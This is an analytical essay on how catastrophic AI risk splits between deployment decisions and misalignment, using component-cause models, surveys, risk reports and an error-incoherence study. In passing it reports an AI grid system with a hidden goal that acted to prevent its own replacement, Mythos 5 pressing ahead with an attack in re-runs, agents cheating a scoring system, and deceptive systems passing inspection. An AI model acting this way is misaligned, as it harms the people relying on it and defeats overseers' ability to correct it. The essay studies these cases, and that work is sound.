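The White House finalised the framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so its effect on safety is hard to judge. The plan would exempt lower-cost open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). Government testers might notice signs of misalignment during their 30 days, if they look for them. But a test of hacking ability is weak evidence of whether a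 model can run a grid in winter, and the developer may already have used the model internally for months before offering access.

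## How much of the risk comes from deployment decisions?

A government with a fixed budget for AI safety might want to know whether to spend it on alignment research or on inspectors who check what organisations tested. Knowing what share of the catastrophic risk comes from bad deployment decisions and what share comes from misalignment would help it decide. But some catastrophes would need both causes, and the shares depend heavily on how many of these there are.

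Here, the risk that "comes from" deployment decisions means the harm that would disappear if organisations stopped making inappropriate decisions but kept using AI wherever they had good evidence of safety. A comparison with not using AI at all would be less useful, because using no AI would prevent nearly all of these catastrophes.

### Causes that work together

Epidemiologists face the same problem with disease. Phenylketonuria is an inherited condition in which the body can't properly break down phenylalanine, a substance found in most protein. Babies with the condition suffer brain damage if they eat normally, but those on a special diet largely avoid it, as do babies without the condition. The damage can therefore be attributed entirely to genes or entirely to diet.

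The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman described a general model of such cases in *Causes* (1976). A harm happens when all the *component causes* in a set are present. Removing any one of them stops that set from producing the harm, although a different set might still produce it. The second grid operator's blackout needed a system with a hidden goal, an operator that had given up its veto, and a planned replacement that the system had a reason to prevent. If any one of these had been missing, the region would have kept its power.

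The *attributable share* of a cause is the fraction of harm that would disappear without it. Suppose 100 catastrophes are possible, all equally bad and equally likely, and none involving deliberate misuse. The table divides them in two ways. "Only misalignment" means the system would have got past reasonable verification and limits.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Needs both misalignment and a bad decision | 50 | 10 |
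| Needs only a bad decision | 20 | 20 |
| Needs only misalignment | 30 | 70 |
| Share attributable to bad decisions | 70% | 30% |
| Share attributable to misalignment | 80% | 80% |
| Sum of the shares | 150% | 110% |

In both versions, the sum exceeds 100% by the percentage of catastrophes that need both causes. Bad decisions have a 70% share in version A and a 30% share in version B, so subtracting misalignment's 80% share from 100% would give a figure for bad decisions, 20%, that is too low in both.

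Misaligned systems are involved in 80 catastrophes in each version, but reasonable care would have stopped 50 of them in version A and only 10 in version B. Two people could therefore agree about how dangerous misalignment is and still disagree about how much of the risk comes from deployment decisions, because they disagree about how often a careful organisation would stop a misaligned system.

Averaging over the order in which the two causes are fixed can make the shares add up to 100%. In version A, fixing bad decisions first prevents 70 catastrophes, and then fixing misalignment prevents the other 30. Fixing misalignment first prevents 80, and then fixing bad decisions prevents the other 20. Bad decisions therefore get the average of 70 and 20, or 45%, and misalignment gets the average of 80 and 30, or 55%. Economists call this average the Shapley value. However, it splits the 50 joint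 catastrophes evenly between the two causes, which would hide the fact that fixing either one prevents all 50.

A cause with a larger share also shouldn't necessarily get more of the budget, since nobody can remove a whole cause. Suppose in version A a testing law would prevent half of the catastrophes that involve bad decisions, and a research programme would prevent a quarter of those that involve misalignment. The law would prevent 35 catastrophes and the research 20, even though misalignment has the larger share.

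### What existing estimates measured

Several groups have asked researchers how AI might cause a catastrophe, but they used different categories. In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed 75 researchers in AI safety and governance. They asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to judge how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause. The scenarios were a takeover by a single superintelligent system, a gradual takeover by systems that seek influence, a society that pursues goals which are easy to measure but wrong, a war made worse by AI, and deliberate misuse. Overall, the researchers rated no scenario far more likely than the others, and they disagreed considerably.

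Bad deployment decisions could contribute to nearly all of these scenarios. A catastrophe caused by a false alarm from an untested warning system would probably count as war, and one caused by a system with a hidden goal would count as a takeover, even if someone had deployed that system carelessly. A much larger version of the first grid operator's blackout would have no obvious category except "other".

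In a 2021 survey, Rob Bensinger came closer to asking how much of the risk comes from each cause. He asked people who worked on long-term AI risk how likely the future was to be drastically worse than it could have been for each of two reasons. Among the 44 who replied, the median answer was 20% for too little technical safety research and 30% for AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. The two answers overlap, so adding them would count some futures twice. The second question also combines misalignment with malfunction, because an operator doesn't intend the blackout that an unreliable grid system causes.

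Katja Grace and colleagues published a much larger survey of AI researchers in 2024. One group of respondents gave a median chance of 5% that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Another group, asked specifically about this happening because people could not control AI, gave 10%, even though the narrower outcome can't be more likely than the broader one. If answers are this sensitive to wording, subtracting one survey's figure for misalignment from another's total would not give a meaningful figure for bad deployment.

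None of these three surveys isolated deployment decisions, and all of them predate the incidents of 2026.

Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI includes an estimate that treats deployment as one of several necessary steps. Carlsmith estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070 by multiplying six probabilities:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

In order, these are the chances that suitably advanced systems become feasible, that people have strong incentives to build them, that safe ones are much harder to build than ones that merely look attractive to deploy, that some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways, that this grows into the disempowerment of humanity, and that the result is an existential catastrophe. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. (Carlsmith later raised the total to more than 10%.)

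Every catastrophe in this estimate requires misalignment, so the share attributable to misalignment is 100% by construction. Halving the chance that deployed systems seek power in harmful ways, perhaps by deploying fewer doubtful ones, would halve the total risk. But this doesn't show how much of the risk comes from *inappropriate* decisions, because some of the systems might have fooled careful organisations. The estimate also leaves out malfunctions, which were outside its scope.

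Part of the difficulty is that people choose risk categories for different purposes. Chin calls researchers' coverage and classification of catastrophic AI risks "fairly subjective". Chin's six categories are weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental risk and geopolitical risk. Chin includes the first three because leading developers usually test for them. A survey based on this list would have no category for careless deployment by a hospital or grid operator.

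Sienicki and Sienicki separate organisational failure and competitive deployment from misalignment, but they decline to estimate the probability of extinction from any of them. They also warn against combining the causes into one universal risk equation, because each may work differently and need different safeguards. This is also a fair criticism of the 100 invented catastrophes. The table shows how the shares relate to each other, but it can't be used to estimate them.

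### Low risk for a different reason

Misalignment and a bad deployment decision can lead to a catastrophe only if the system is capable of causing one. In Rothman's terms, capability is another component cause, and it may be the one that is currently missing.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives several reasons for thinking that the risk from misaligned models is low. Its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (roughly, the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing). They are also very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere without the company knowing about it. If a model did try to cause a catastrophe, safeguards would have some chance of stopping it.

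In October, three METR researchers assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of alignment training or safeguards. They thought Anthropic's report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that the company had withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

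The review was relatively lightweight and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions during the publication process. Since the reviewers criticised the company's evidence quite sharply, the possibility of a veto probably didn't make them much more favourable.

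If Jurkovic and colleagues are right, we can infer little from the present low risk about how well Anthropic has aligned its models or how carefully it deploys them. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is capable of causing a catastrophe, a 10% chance that it is misaligned in a way that would lead it to cause one, and a 50% chance that the organisation's limits fail. If these are independent, the risk is 0.01 × 0.10 × 0.50, or 1 in 2,000. If a more advanced model has a 50% chance of being capable of causing a catastrophe, and the chances of misalignment and of the limits failing stay the same, the risk is 1 in 40, which is fifty times higher.

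This first figure appears to be rising. In February, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) put the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 at very low but not negligible. By November, METR had used far greater access to Anthropic's private data to examine the related danger that AI models could speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic also says one limitation of its argument is that capabilities and harmful tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

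The August report also shows how an organisation's mistakes can raise a risk rating without any change in a model's goals. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, Anthropic's rating for known kinds of chemical and biological weapons also worsened after the company disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens how people use a model. The weapons risk concerns misuse, but the gap was an operational failure.

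### Would advanced AI fail by accident or on purpose?

Bad deployment decisions could account for more of the risk if more capable systems mostly fail in random ways, while misalignment could account for more if they mostly fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goals. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure which kind of failure becomes more common as systems become more capable.

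They gave a model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided its errors into two parts. *Bias* is the part that stays the same from one attempt to the next, and *variance* is the part that changes:

error = bias² + variance

A model's *error-incoherence* is the fraction of its error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, where the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, where its mistakes have no consistent direction.

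Suppose a model passes a pass-or-fail test a fraction p of the time. Its error is 1 − p, which is the sum of a squared bias of (1 − p)² and a variance of p(1 − p). If it fails 20 times in 100, its error is 0.20, with 0.04 from squared bias and 0.16 from variance, so its error-incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, is 80%. If it fails 90 times in 100, its error-incoherence is 10%.

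Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models on software repairs and on questions about science, general knowledge and safety. The longer the models spent reasoning or acting, the more incoherent their errors became. This was partly because harder tasks take longer, but the pattern also held when the researchers split the attempts at each science question or software repair into longer and shorter ones. The longer attempts were much less consistent, though about equally successful.

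The effect of model size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models became larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they seemed to learn the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

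Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. This would strengthen the case for blaming deployment decisions, because organisations can do a lot to reduce inconsistent errors, for instance by averaging several attempts. In the example of the model that fails 20 times in 100, averaging four independent attempts would cut the variance from 0.16 to 0.04 and the total error from 0.20 to 0.08. It would not reduce the bias. As the researchers point out, it would also not help much with irreversible actions, and high-stakes roles often involve these.

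But error-incoherence is not a very good measure of whether a system has an unintended goal. If the first grid operator's system misread frozen sensors in the same way every time, its error would be pure bias, even though its goal was to keep the power on. A misaligned system can also be inconsistent. In Anthropic's re-runs, Mythos 5 went ahead with its attack about 45% of the time. If each run is scored as a pass or a fail, its error-incoherence is about 55%, but Anthropic concluded that the model had a reckless tendency. On the same scoring, a system that betrayed its owner in one run out of 100 would have an error-incoherence of 99%.

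The tasks in the study also had clear right answers, and the researchers believe that training had not rewarded the models for the wrong thing in any important way. Where training does reward the wrong thing, they worry that the resulting bias would become the main source of error as other errors shrink. OpenAI's agents, which spent days trying to cheat a scoring system, give some reason for that worry. The three named commercial models in the study date from 2025, so its results may not apply to agents like these.

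Even a perfect measure of error-incoherence would give only the share of errors that are random. As with incident counts, that share may be very different from the share of catastrophes that random errors cause.

### Mostly deployment, mostly misalignment or mostly both

People who disagree about the size of the risk from deployment decisions mainly disagree about how many possible catastrophes need only a malfunction and a bad decision, and about how often reasonable verification and limits would stop a misaligned system from causing a catastrophe. The table illustrates each view with invented values for both quantities, out of 100 possible catastrophes.

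| View | Catastrophes without misalignment | Misaligned systems that reasonable care would stop | Share attributable to bad decisions | Share attributable to misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly deployment | 80 | 50% | 90% | 20% |
| Mostly misalignment | 10 | 10% | 19% | 90% |
| Mostly both | 10 | 90% | 91% | 90% |

Bad decisions account for almost the same share of the risk under "mostly deployment" as under "mostly both". So someone who says 90% of the risk comes from deployment decisions might think alignment research could prevent most catastrophes, or very few.

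One argument for *mostly deployment* is that a malfunction doesn't require a very capable system. A crude warning system could falsely report a nuclear attack, whereas a takeover would need abilities that models probably still lack, if METR is right. Sienicki and Sienicki similarly note that fairly limited systems can be hard to control if organisations use many of them or connect them to important decisions. The organisations that use AI may also be less prepared than its developers, since Chin describes risk management downstream of the most advanced models as less mature.

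This view is right only if a malfunction can grow into a catastrophe before anyone stops it, which is plausible for nuclear warning systems but much less so for most other jobs given to AI. The past accidents and counts of AI incidents can't settle the question, because none of those events came close to a catastrophe.

Greater capability could raise or lower the risk from malfunctions. If systems become ten times more reliable but organisations give them twenty times as many critical jobs, malfunctions double. More capable systems could also make catastrophes from misalignment possible for the first time. Deployment decisions might therefore account for most of the risk today but a much smaller share later, even if the number of malfunctions grew.

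People who think the risk is *mostly misalignment* expect that organisations can contain malfunctions but not hidden goals. A deceptive system could pass a careful organisation's inspection, so better deployment decisions would prevent only a few of the catastrophes it might cause. Anthropic's assessment gives this view some support. The company considers its safeguards likely to prevent catastrophic harm from misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in particular contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to prevent it when the misalignment is unknown and affects a model's behaviour in all contexts.

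Anthropic also considers catastrophic harm less likely from customers' use of its models than from use inside the company. If so, more care by a hospital or grid operator would leave most of the danger unchanged. But giving a model a job inside Anthropic is a deployment decision too. This evidence suggests that AI developers may make the most important deployment decisions, but it doesn't show that such decisions matter less.

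Developers have a lot of freedom in deciding how to deploy AI. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, who has investigated AI companies' conduct. Calvin objects that Anthropic supplemented its main safety policy with a weaker framework that has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility could help a company respond to new evidence, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether an internal deployment met any fixed standard.

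The *mostly both* view fits the hacking incidents of 2026 best. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines AISI's incident with Mythos 5 for evidence about the model's alignment. It reports that AISI has since stopped leaving internet access on as standard practice. Each organisation has concentrated on the part it controls, Anthropic on the model and AISI on the test setup, and fixing either one would probably have prevented most of the harm.

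Public arguments about such incidents often treat the two components as competing explanations. According to the complaint that Mowshowitz relays, Anthropic told Congress in a letter that misconfiguration explained its own incidents and that they were not evidence of misaligned goals. It later walked this back. Under Rothman's model of causation, a misconfigured test environment and a reckless AI model can both be component causes of the same harm, so the company did not have to choose between them.

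If most catastrophes require both a misaligned system and a failure of the organisation's limits on it, partial improvements reduce the risk more than they otherwise would. Halving the chance of misalignment and, independently, the chance that the limits fail would cut the risk of these catastrophes by three quarters. This is fairly hopeful, but it assumes that reasonable care would stop most misaligned systems. The known incidents probably exaggerate how often care would succeed, because people are more likely to discover misalignment in a system that is bad at hiding it.

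Mowshowitz describes a similar disagreement about Anthropic as a whole. Its failures look fixable if it mainly needs to run its operations well and care about safety, but if the problems go well beyond that, the outlook is grim for every developer, even a well-run one.

The hopeful version may not hold as AI systems become more capable. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a *capability–control gap* between what AI systems can do and society's combined ability to evaluate, monitor and stop them. The gap grows whenever capabilities improve faster than controls. Neither capability nor control has an agreed unit of measurement, and a growing gap isn't necessarily dangerous if the controls had plenty of margin to begin with. But if models learn to evade inspection faster than inspectors improve, catastrophes that now need both misalignment and a bad decision will need only misalignment, as in the change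 from version A to version B. Bad decisions would then account for a smaller share of the risk, even if organisations were as careless as before, because careful decisions would no longer prevent those catastrophes.
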